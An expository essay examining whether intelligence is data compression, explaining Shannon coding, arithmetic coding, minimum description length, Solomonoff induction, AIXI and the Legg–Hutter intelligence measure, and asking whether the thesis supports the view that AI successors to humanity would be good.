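# Intelligence as compression, and whether it makes compression good in itself

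## What the compression thesis says and why it matters for value

The compression thesis is the claim that intelligence is closely tied to data compression, the rewriting of data in fewer bits. Theorists mean lossless compression, which allows the original to be recovered exactly, as a zip file does. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work on information theory in 1948 and 1951. Large language models, which can compress text because they predict it, have renewed interest in the idea. The thesis belongs to computer science, but it may also bear on ethics. If intelligence is fundamentally compression, someone who thinks intelligence is good in itself may have to say the same of compression, and may then see machines that compress better than people as worthy successors to humanity.

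In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a contest in compressing Wikipedia, shows how the same knowledge can help someone both compress data and predict what comes next. His example is a string of 1,000 digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who sees no pattern in it needs about 3,300 bits to write it down and will guess the 1,001st digit correctly about one time in ten. Someone who recognises the first 1,000 decimals of π can replace the string with a short program that computes π, then run the program one step further to get the next digit, 3. The program needs hardly more room to print a million digits than a thousand, so the saving grows with the length of the string.

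Hutter then takes two steps. The first, which is mathematical and general, is that the better one can compress, the better one can predict. Arithmetic coding connects the two by turning a predictor's probabilities into a short file. The second step is about behaviour. Hutter thinks that predicting an environment well is key to acting well in it. The digits of π illustrate only the first step, because knowing that the next digit is a 3 is useful only if there is something to do with that knowledge, such as placing a bet, and the digits alone don't provide that.

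### Three strengths of the thesis

People who accept the thesis mean different things by it. The weakest version, the *measure claim*, is that compression tracks intelligence, so a file size can serve as a score. Hutter says almost exactly this when he explains his contest, the Hutter Prize, on the grounds that "compression ratios can be regarded as intelligence measures". On the contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, he writes more cautiously that compressing well is "closely related to intelligence". He wants such a measure, he explains, because intelligence is a slippery concept and file sizes are hard numbers. To shrink a text, a program has to find regularities in it, which is difficult, so a program that beats the current record is probably smarter than its predecessors. This doesn't settle what intelligence is, because compression could track intelligence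 without being the same thing, as a tree's rings track its age.

Recent experimental work mostly makes claims of this strength. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports a nearly linear relation between how well language models compress a body of text and how well they score on benchmarks. "Intelligence" here means an average of benchmark scores, which is much narrower than what Hutter means by it. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) takes that correlation as a sign that compression ability is a useful measure of intelligence. It then extends the measurement from single models to whole systems that use tools and respond to feedback, because such systems can do things the model alone cannot.

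The *component claim* is that compression is a necessary part of intelligence, but only a part. Hutter takes this position when he turns from measuring intelligence to defining it. Informally, he describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He writes that a formal definition needs two concepts, compression and utility maximisation, and that the other things people associate with intelligence, such as creativity, deduction and language, emerge from those two. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how well they serve the agent's goals. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, uses compression to forecast outcomes and a utility function to choose which of them to aim for. Two agents could share the same compressor and expect the same future, yet work against each other because their goals differ.

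A 2025 paper, *The KoLMogorov Test*, opens with the sentence "Compression is at the heart of intelligence." This amounts only to the component claim, that compression is one part of intelligence. In the test, a language model has to write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence, so compression is used as a measure.

The *identity claim* is that intelligence is compression. Matt Mahoney, who set up a public benchmark for text compressors, comes closest to stating it outright. Two headings in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) are "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence" and "Text Compression is Equivalent to AI", though the arguments beneath them are narrower.

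Under the first heading, Mahoney relies on a 2000 proof by Hutter about an agent that collects reward in an unknown environment which a computer could simulate. As Mahoney summarises the result, the agent's best policy is to guess that the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far controls the environment. Finding that program is a compression problem. But the set-up includes a reward signal from the start, so the equivalence covers agents that already have something to pursue. This is close to the component claim, although the heading suggests something stronger.

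Under the second heading, Mahoney argues from the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the machine can compute the probability P(s) of any string s that people might write. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can then compute P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q), the probability that a person would reply a to q. If it draws its answers from that distribution, and the judge and the human contestant share the same P, the judge cannot tell the two apart. Mahoney adds that dropping the assumption of a shared P only helps the machine, because the judge will then expect some variation between individuals. An ideal text compressor needs the same P, so he concludes that perfect text compression, "if it were possible", is equivalent to passing the Turing test. He writes that whether work on his benchmark would lead to AI "is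 not known."

People often cite identity claims by two other authors alongside the compression thesis, but neither claim is about intelligence. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression". In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (2002), he treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the observations, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. A theory as long as the data it accounts for explains nothing, since one might as well list the data. His thesis is about what it is to understand something and does not involve an agent's goals. He even wonders whether the preference for simplicity reflects the human mind more than the universe.

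Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the other claim in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. A machine-made transcript appears in a LessWrong post, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He said that "compression is prediction", meaning that every compressor corresponds to a predictor and vice versa. He wanted to explain why unsupervised learning, in which a system trains on raw data without labelled answers, helps with tasks the system wasn't trained to do. Suppose a very good compressor is given two large files together. It will use patterns in one to shorten the other, and the bits it saves over compressing them separately measure the structure they share. In the same way, training on raw text helps with a later task because the text and the task share structure. Sutskever granted that the whole account could be given in terms of prediction, and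 that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without referring to compression. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* also reported the talk as an account of learning.

So writers in this literature equate compression with at least three different things: intelligence in Mahoney's headings, understanding in Chaitin, and prediction in Sutskever. Summaries blur these claims, usually in favor of the strongest. The introduction to *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* lists researchers, including Mahoney and Hutter, who suggest that compression and intelligence are "fundamentally equivalent". That is fair to Mahoney's headings, but compression is only one of two ingredients in Hutter's definition of intelligence. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* shifts between claims within one sentence. It starts from research that holds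 that understanding something is "closely related" to describing it simply, and ends by saying that intelligence "corresponds to" the ability to compress, with only the word "intuitively" as a hedge.

Word order can also change the claim. In *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, James Bowery (2023), who first suggested Wikipedia as a compression benchmark, quotes Chaitin as saying "Compression is comprehension" to argue that the Hutter Prize is about comprehending knowledge and matters more than a contest in language modelling. Chaitin actually wrote that comprehension is compression. On a natural reading, this means that whoever understands something has compressed it. The reversed version suggests that whatever compresses something has understood it, so an ordinary zip program would have some understanding of every file it compresses.

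Hutter is partly responsible for the confusion. His FAQ includes the line "Lossless compression implies AI", and the prize page offers reading on the "Compression=AI Paradigm". But both are slogans, and the first comes from a list of reasons for choosing lossless over lossy compression in the contest. When he defines intelligence, he names compression and utility maximisation together. It seems right to go by the definition and count Hutter as a defender of the measure claim and the component claim.

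### Successionism and two kinds of value

Successionism is the view that it could be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. A baker without heirs might hand the shop to a stranger who bakes better bread and count this a gain, because what mattered was the bread. Successionists think of humanity's place in the world in roughly this way. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a LessWrong essay that opposes the view, attributes the name to Andrew Critch.

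The essay distinguishes two forms of successionism. Control successionists hold that AI systems should steer the future in place of human judgement. Experiential successionists hold that a universe with AI systems but no humans or other organic life could still have moral worth, perhaps more than ours. Critics wrote several of the available definitions, and the wording reflects their views. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that frame the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and the Vox podcast The Gray Area describes a movement that regards AI as humanity's "rightful successor". These are not quite the same view, since a person may think the replacement inevitable and hate the thought of it. The broader definition also covers milder cases. For example, a commenter under the LessWrong essay imagines someone who comes to prefer a compassionate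 future AI to any children they might have had and lets it carry on as their descendant.

A thing has *intrinsic value* if it is good in itself, and *instrumental value* if it is good for what it brings about. Someone with a headache values a painkiller instrumentally and the relief for its own sake. If the headache went away unaided, they would still welcome the relief but have no use for the pill.

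Compression is an obvious candidate for what a successionist could value. According to the LessWrong essay, the core idea of both forms of successionism is that moral value is abstract and has no special connection to an ape-descended species. A count of bits saved is very abstract, and its definition doesn't refer to any species. One commenter includes Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string) and formal definitions of intelligence among the things the essay warns against maximising.

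### The argument from intelligence to succession

The argument connecting the compression thesis to succession, as reconstructed here, has four steps. The first comes from writing on compression and the last from the debate over successors.

1. Intelligence is compression.
2. Intelligence is intrinsically good.
3. So compression is intrinsically good.
4. So better compressors have a claim to succeed us.

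Line 1, the identity claim, has mathematical, empirical and conceptual parts. The mathematical part, that a good predictor yields a good compressor, can be proved. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* offers a formal equivalence between good language models of the usual kind, which predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it, and good compression schemes of a particular class. The empirical question is whether systems that compress better also do better at the tasks for which people call each other intelligent. Benchmark results bear on that, and they could have come out otherwise. The conceptual question is whether "intelligence" means only the ability to compress or also includes something else, such as having goals and reaching them.

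Line 2 is purely a value claim, and no theorem or benchmark bears on it directly. The word "intrinsically" makes it demanding. Someone who values intelligence only because it helps cure diseases and build bridges values it instrumentally, and has not accepted line 2.

Line 3 is inferred by replacing "intelligence" in line 2 with "compression", based on the "is" in line 1. This evaluative conclusion therefore rests on one premise about what intelligence is and another about what is good.

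Line 4 is also evaluative, but it adds two assumptions. The first, an empirical one, is that AI systems will compress better than humans do. Taken literally, this was true long ago. Mahoney concedes that people can tell likely sentences from unlikely ones but cannot compress text efficiently, because lossless coding requires exactly repeatable probabilities and neurons are noisy. If the comparison is between predictions, it has to be settled by measurement. The second assumption, an evaluative one, is that a being with more of an intrinsic good has a claim to the place of a being with less.

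## Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Morse code gives short signals to E and T, the most common letters in English, and long ones to rare letters such as Q and Z. Knowing which letters are likely therefore saves transmission time. The mathematical part of the identity claim builds on this idea. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how much this method can shorten messages, and his result relates the length of a message to its probability.

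### What a symbol costs

Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each independently of the others. Codewords of equal length would use two bits per letter. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon gave A the codeword 0, B 10, C 110 and D 111, which reduces the average to 1.75 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split 0110 into 0 and 110, meaning A and C, without spaces between codewords.

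Each letter's codeword here is −log2 p bits long, where p is the letter's probability, so A takes one bit, B takes two, and C and D take three each. These lengths are the best choice because the codewords must share a limited supply of bit strings. Once A has the codeword 0, no other codeword may start with 0, which uses up half of all possible bit strings. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter of them, and a codeword of ℓ bits uses up a share of 2^−ℓ. The shares cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality), so a shorter codeword for one letter means longer ones for others. The average length is smallest when each letter's share equals its probability, and setting 2^−ℓ = p gives ℓ = −log2 p. By this formula, a symbol that is certain to come needs no bits, and one with a chance of one in a thousand needs about ten.

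The average of these ideal lengths, weighted by how often each letter occurs, is the *entropy* of the source, and Shannon proved that no lossless code can have a shorter average length. But the ideal lengths are rarely whole numbers of bits, and codewords have to be. A letter with probability 0.8, for example, should take 0.32 bits. Huffman codes, which zip files use, give each letter its own codeword and so use at least one bit for it. Mahoney (2010) points out in *Data Compression Explained* that they therefore achieve no compression with a two-letter alphabet.

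### Arithmetic coding, step by step

Arithmetic coding avoids the rounding by giving a single codeword to the whole message. For example, suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b at every step. To encode the string "aab", the encoder starts with the interval [0, 1), all numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. At each letter, it divides the current interval in proportion to the probabilities, with a's part below b's, and keeps the part for the letter that occurred.

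1. The first letter is a, so the encoder keeps the lower 80%, which is [0, 0.8).
2. The second letter is a again, and the lower 80% of that is [0, 0.64).
3. The third letter is b, and the upper 20% of that is [0.512, 0.64).

The final interval is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 wide, which is the probability of the string. The ideal code length is therefore −log2 0.128, or 2.97 bits.

The last step is to write the interval for "aab", [0.512, 0.64), in bits. The first bit of a binary fraction selects one half of [0, 1), the second selects one half of that half, and so on. The code 1001 selects [0.5625, 0.625), which lies wholly inside the target interval. No three-bit code does, since 100 selects [0.5, 0.625), which begins too low, and 101 selects [0.625, 0.75), which ends too high. So "aab" gets the four-bit code 1001. The decoder reads this as 0.5625 and repeats the divisions. The number is below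 0.8, so the first letter is a. It is also below 0.64, so the second is a, and above 0.512, so the third is b. The decoder also needs an agreed length or an end marker to know that the message stops there.

Encoding these three letters takes four bits, one more than writing 0 for a and 1 for b. But the code now rounds once per message instead of once per letter, and the rounding wastes less than two bits however long the message is. If a source really does emit 80% a's and 20% b's, a thousand letters take about 722 bits on average, plus the bits lost to rounding.

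Part of the idea is already in one of Shannon's proofs, where he lists all messages of a given length from the most to the least probable and encodes each one as the total probability of those before it, written in binary. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, computes such a number letter by letter, without drawing up the list. The probabilities can therefore change at every step, provided the decoder can compute the same ones. After a q, for example, the encoder can assign nearly all the probability to u. A language model can supply these probabilities because it produces a new set for each next piece of text.

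### The cost of a wrong model

Arithmetic coding can encode a file with accurate or inaccurate probabilities, but their accuracy affects the file's length. Suppose a source emits a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities uses 0.152 bits for each a and 3.32 for each b, an average of 0.469 bits per letter, which is the entropy of the source. A model that gives each letter a probability of 50% uses one bit per letter. The same calculation gives the average length for other models.

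| Probability the model gives to a | Average bits per letter | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.208 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.529 |

The excess over the entropy is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p(x) is the true probability of a symbol x and q(x) is the model's, the divergence is the sum over all symbols of p(x) log2 [p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The average number of bits per symbol is the *cross-entropy*, which is the entropy plus this divergence.

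Overconfidence lengthens the code about as much as ignorance does. The model at 99.9% does hardly better than a coin toss, because it needs ten bits to encode each b. A model that gave b no chance would need an infinitely long code for the first one. Mahoney notes that models that estimate probabilities by counting can avoid this by starting every count at one.

In this theory, prediction is equivalent to compression when predicting means assigning accurate probabilities, which is a stricter standard than usually guessing right. The last four models in the table would all lead someone to guess that the next letter is a, and that guess would be right 90% of the time. Yet the worst of these models produces a file more than twice as long as the best.

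Developers train language models to minimise the same cross-entropy. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that ordinary training already aims at maximum compression, whether or not anyone writes a compressed file. Training software usually reports the loss in natural logarithms, so a loss of 2 per token (a word or piece of a word) is about 2.9 bits. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. Nobody can say exactly how much divergence is left, because calculating the entropy would require the true probabilities of human writing, which are unknown.

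### From compressor back to predictor

Conversely, a compressor's file lengths imply predictions, even if its programmer never thought about probability. If its code satisfies the Kraft inequality, 2^−ℓ can serve as the probability of a file that compresses to ℓ bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes lengths and probabilities as "interchangeable up to integer rounding".

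To get a prediction, one compresses the text so far, then compresses it again with each possible next symbol added. If ℓ(x) is the compressed length of the text x, and ℓ(xb) its length with the symbol b added, then

P(b | x) = 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb)).

If a compressor shrinks the text so far to 1,000 bits, and adding an e brings it to 1,002 while adding a q brings it to 1,009, then the e takes 2 more bits and the q takes 9. That gives e a probability of 1/4 and q a probability of 1/512. With a real compressor, the probabilities may not add up to 1, and one has to rescale them. Delétang and colleagues used this method to make gzip, an everyday file compressor, continue texts and images.

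Predicting by compressing every possible continuation takes too much computation in many settings, according to Stanford Data Compression Class' *Context based arithmetic coding*. Gzip also poses a problem because it saves space by replacing whole repeated phrases with short references, so testing one extra character at a time misses any saving that appears only once the phrase is complete. Gzip still yields a predictor, but its character-by-character predictions lose some of the regularity it uses to compress.

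### Paying for the model

So far the receiver has had the model for nothing, and on those terms it is easy to cheat. Mahoney notes that a contestant could compress a benchmark file to an empty one by hiding a copy of it in the decompressor. Fair accounting therefore adds the length of the model, L(M), to the length of the data X encoded with its help:

L(M) + log2 1/P(X|M).

This is a *two-part code*. Choosing the model with the smallest total is the *minimum description length* principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978.

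The Hutter Prize FAQ describes two extreme models that gain nothing. Suppose the data are 1,000 letters, 900 of them "a" and the rest "b", in no particular order. One extreme is a model that gives this exact string a probability of 1. The data then take no bits to encode, but the model has to contain the string, so the total is no smaller. The other extreme is a model that gives each letter 50%, which takes almost no space but leaves the data at 1,000 bits. A model between these extremes, which gives "a" 90% and "b" 10%, brings the data down to 469 bits. Storing the 90% to three decimal places adds about ten bits, for a total of about 479.

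Ten bits is a slight overestimate. For simple models, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the extra length of a suitable code as roughly (k/2) log2 N bits, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and N the number of observations. With one parameter, that is about five bits for a thousand letters and ten bits for a million, so the model's share of the total soon becomes trivial as the text gets longer.

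The same accounting discourages overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as laws. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses the example of fitting a curve to scattered points. A curve with a complicated enough formula can hit every point exactly, but it will usually miss new points from the same source by a wide margin, and its coefficients take many bits to write down. A simpler curve that misses each point slightly tends to give a shorter total description and better predictions.

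The difficulty is in defining L(M), the length of the model's description. Grünwald concedes that the same hypothesis may have a long description in one code and a short one in another, which threatens to make the choice of model arbitrary. One remedy is to use Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of length, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Practical versions of the method consider only a limited class of models, such as polynomials, and miss any regularity that those models can't express.

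For language models, it matters a great deal whether the compressed size includes the model's parameters. Delétang and colleagues count two bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters adds 140 gigabytes, and they tested it on files of one gigabyte. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* leaves the parameters out, on the grounds that their size becomes negligible over enough data. That is reasonable for comparing how well models predict, but a contest to make the smallest files would have to count them.

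### Learning while encoding

A sender can avoid transmitting the model at all. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, using the example of Alice and Bob, who have the same pictures. Alice also has the labels and wants to send them to Bob. They agree beforehand on an untrained neural network and on every detail of how to train it. Alice encodes the first batch of labels using the untrained network's predictions, which are poor, so this batch takes many bits. After Bob decodes it, both train their own copies of the network on the batch and get identical, slightly better networks, which they use for the second batch. They repeat this for each later batch. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any of its parameters.

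This is *online coding*, which statisticians also call prequential coding. The model still adds bits to Alice's message, because its early predictions are bad. Suppose she sends the string "aab" using a predictor that starts with a count of one for each letter and adds to the counts as it goes. It gives the first "a" a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the "b" 1/4. The product is 1/12, so the string takes 3.58 bits. With hindsight, the best fixed probabilities are 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b", which would have taken 2.75 bits. The difference of 0.83 bits is the *regret*, the extra length that comes from having to learn the probabilities along the way.

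For codes based on simple letter counts, Mahoney thinks neither approach compresses better, because the space saved by not sending the model is lost to poorer estimates early in the file. But for large neural networks, Delétang and colleagues cite earlier work by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier in which online coding compressed better, though the receiver has to repeat the entire training.

Memorization alone also doesn't help in online coding, because a program that only stores what it has seen will predict the next batch no better than before. Networks with low regret should therefore do well on new examples, and Yang and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled images. Regret correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for networks that fit their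 training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the bits needed to describe what the network learned. The experiments cover only two collections of small images, but they support the idea that compressing well, when the bits needed to describe the model are counted, goes along with learning something general.

### Why no compressor works on everything

No lossless compressor can shorten every string. There are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so a compressor that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same code, and the decompressor could not recover both. The same holds at every length, since there are 2^n strings of n bits and 2^n − 1 shorter ones. Nor can any compressor shorten most strings by much. Mahoney calculates that fewer than 0.4% of strings can shrink by one byte. A compressor that shortens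 some strings must lengthen others, although it can limit the increase to one bit by using that bit to mark data it has left unchanged.

Zip programs are useful because the files people store, such as letters, photographs and software, are full of regularities. A compressor works when its built-in assumptions match the regularities in the file. Data that look random under one set of assumptions, such as the digits of π, may be very simple under another. Mahoney gives the example of a million zero bytes encrypted with a password. The encrypted file looks like noise, but anyone who knows the password can describe it in a sentence.

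A compressor is good only at compressing particular kinds of data, and it barely shortens most strings. Anyone who says that intelligence is compression therefore has to specify what the data are, or how much each possible kind of data should count.

### Where the proof stops

Mahoney sums up his subject as "Compression = modeling + coding", and adds that coding is a solved problem while the best possible modelling is not computable. The equivalence between prediction and compression is a result about coding. Both tasks require the same probabilities, so anyone who can do one can, in principle, do the other. The equivalence doesn't show how to find good probabilities, which seems to be the part that might take intelligence.

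The equivalence between prediction and compression also holds for stupid predictors. The rule that always assigns "a" a probability of 80% is both a predictor and a compressor, and nobody would call it intelligent. Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but his theory did not rely on that meaning, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Someone can therefore accept every theorem here and still doubt that predicting or compressing text amounts to intelligence.

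## From compression to an ideal agent: Solomonoff, Hutter and Legg

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to decide how much each possible kind of data should count. His predictor allows for every pattern a computer could produce and gives simple patterns more weight. Marcus Hutter later built an ideal agent, AIXI, around this predictor, and he and Shane Legg then turned the theory of AIXI into a definition of intelligence. Their work is the most rigorous support for the compression thesis, and it also shows which parts of an intelligent agent come from compression and which don't.

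### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, including simulations of other computers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity despite its length because a short loop prints it. Most long strings have high complexity, for the same reason that no compressor can shorten most strings by much.

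The value of K depends on U, which theorists call the *reference machine*. A job that takes one instruction on one computer may take fifty on another. But any universal computer can simulate any other. If the simulator is 500 bits long, switching computers adds at most 500 bits to the complexity of any string, which hardly matters for a string of a billion bits.

No program can compute K for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x does not always work, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A compressed file together with its decompressor gives only an upper limit on K, since a shorter description may exist.

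### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have to find the shortest program, because it uses all the programs that fit the data. It gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out copies of a program with useless bits added at the end. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also describe this kind of sum as the chance of getting the data from a universal computer that runs random bits as its program. A particular ten-bit program turns up once in 1,024 tries.

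The shortest program usually contributes a large share of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)) (*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, 2009). The code length of x under Solomonoff's predictor is therefore close to K(x), so this ideal predictor is also nearly an ideal compressor.

The probability that symbol b follows the sequence x is M(xb) divided by M(x). Legg and Hutter discuss an IQ-test question that begins 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, using the rule 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. Suppose the program for the simple rule takes 20 bits and the program for the long formula takes 50. The simple rule then has 2^30 times the weight, which makes 10 about a billion times as probable as 58. If the next number turned out to be 58, the program for 2k would be ruled out and the longer one would remain. The method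 gives simple explanations more weight, as Occam's razor recommends, but keeps complicated ones until the data contradict them.

### Why a simple source costs few mistakes

One can also write M as a weighted mixture of all computable sources of data. If μ is one such source and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, then μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture. The other sources can only add to the total, so for every string x,

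M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x),

up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on x. Theorists call this property *dominance*. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about code lengths:

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + K(μ).

Solomonoff's predictor thus needs at most about K(μ) more bits than someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. A million letters from the earlier source of 90% a's and 10% b's take about 469,000 bits with the right probabilities. If a 100-bit program can compute those probabilities, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about 100 bits more, even after a billion letters. The expected excess is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at every step, so the predictor's total error is finite even over an endless sequence, and its average error per letter shrinks towards zero.

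For a source with no randomness, the bound limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the data are bits and the predictor always guesses the likelier one. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the actual bit held at most half of it. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after K mistakes at most 2^(−K) is left. The correct program started with that much and never loses it, so the predictor can make at most K mistakes, which is a small number when the source is simple. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes on them, even though the digits never end.

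*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* describes Solomonoff's scheme as a universal but uncomputable solution to all "passive" prediction problems. These are problems in which the predictor's guesses don't affect what happens next, as in forecasting the weather but not in driving a car.

### AIXI: a predictor joined to a planner

In Hutter's theory, an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. In chess, the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

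If the agent knew the probability of every outcome, it could work through the possible futures and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats this as ordinary decision theory and says there is nothing remarkable in it. AIXI is for the case where the agent doesn't know the probabilities, and uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture in their place. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

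a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the predictor, which covers every program q that would produce the given observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and gives each the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). The square brackets contain the future reward. The alternating maxima and sums are the planner, which picks the best action at each of the agent's turns and averages over the environment's possible responses. Chess programs search in a similar way, alternating between their own moves and the opponent's. AIXI learns because the programs that failed to match what happened drop out of the last sum after each cycle.

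For example, suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and has one decision left, whether to open a water valve it has never used. It gets a reward of 1 if the plants live and 0 if they die. Two programs fit everything it has seen. Program A is 10 bits long, and in it the plants live if the agent waters them and die if it doesn't. Program B is 12 bits long and has the opposite outcomes, perhaps because the soil is already waterlogged. A is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight of B, and the agent gives it a probability of 80%. Opening the valve has an expected reward of 0.8 and leaving it shut has 0.2, so the agent opens it.

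Compression contributes only the 80% and 20% figures here. The value of living plants comes from the reward, which Hutter expects people to supply because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They started from the informal idea of an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

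Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V^π_μ.

- π is the agent, which the definition treats as a rule giving the probability of each action after each possible history. The agent's inner workings are irrelevant, so π could be a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
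- V^π_μ is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight in the sum.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

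Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want the measure to reward the use of Occam's razor. They imagine someone who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player will say yes again, but on the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew. The example supports the compression thesis because a good compressor also finds the simplest rule that fits the past.

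But the formula adds up rewards, and better predictions don't always bring more of them. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that worked out every detail would score no higher than one that did nothing. In another example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a much larger reward. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much reward as resting. An agent that only considers the next reward will mostly rest. Letting the same agent plan one step further ahead fixes this without giving it a longer memory.

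The measure also ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after which observations. Deep Blue plays superbly in one fairly complex environment but fails everywhere else, while the simple learner does slightly better than chance almost everywhere. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. This is unsurprising, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI.

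### The same model with the reward reversed

Suppose two agents are in identical greenhouses. One, the gardener, is the agent described above, which maximises the reward r. The other, the wrecker, has the same programs with the same weights and the same planner, but maximises 1 − r.

| Action | Chance that the plants live | Gardener's expected r | Wrecker's expected 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
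| Keep it shut | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The gardener opens the valve and the wrecker keeps it shut, though they agree about what each action would probably do to the plants. They act differently because they use that forecast to pursue opposite goals.

The two agents would also compress the same record of actions, observations and rewards to exactly the same length, because code length depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the events in the record, not on what the agent maximises. Their own records would soon differ, since one greenhouse would probably be full of living plants and the other full of dead ones. But both agents would still compress either record equally well, so nobody could tell from their compression which was the gardener.

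Leike and Hutter use this reversal to show that scoring very low on the Legg–Hutter measure is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. The lowest possible score belongs to what they call AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same mixture as AIXI but minimises reward. Two agents with the same compressor therefore have the highest and lowest scores, so the score cannot depend on compression alone.

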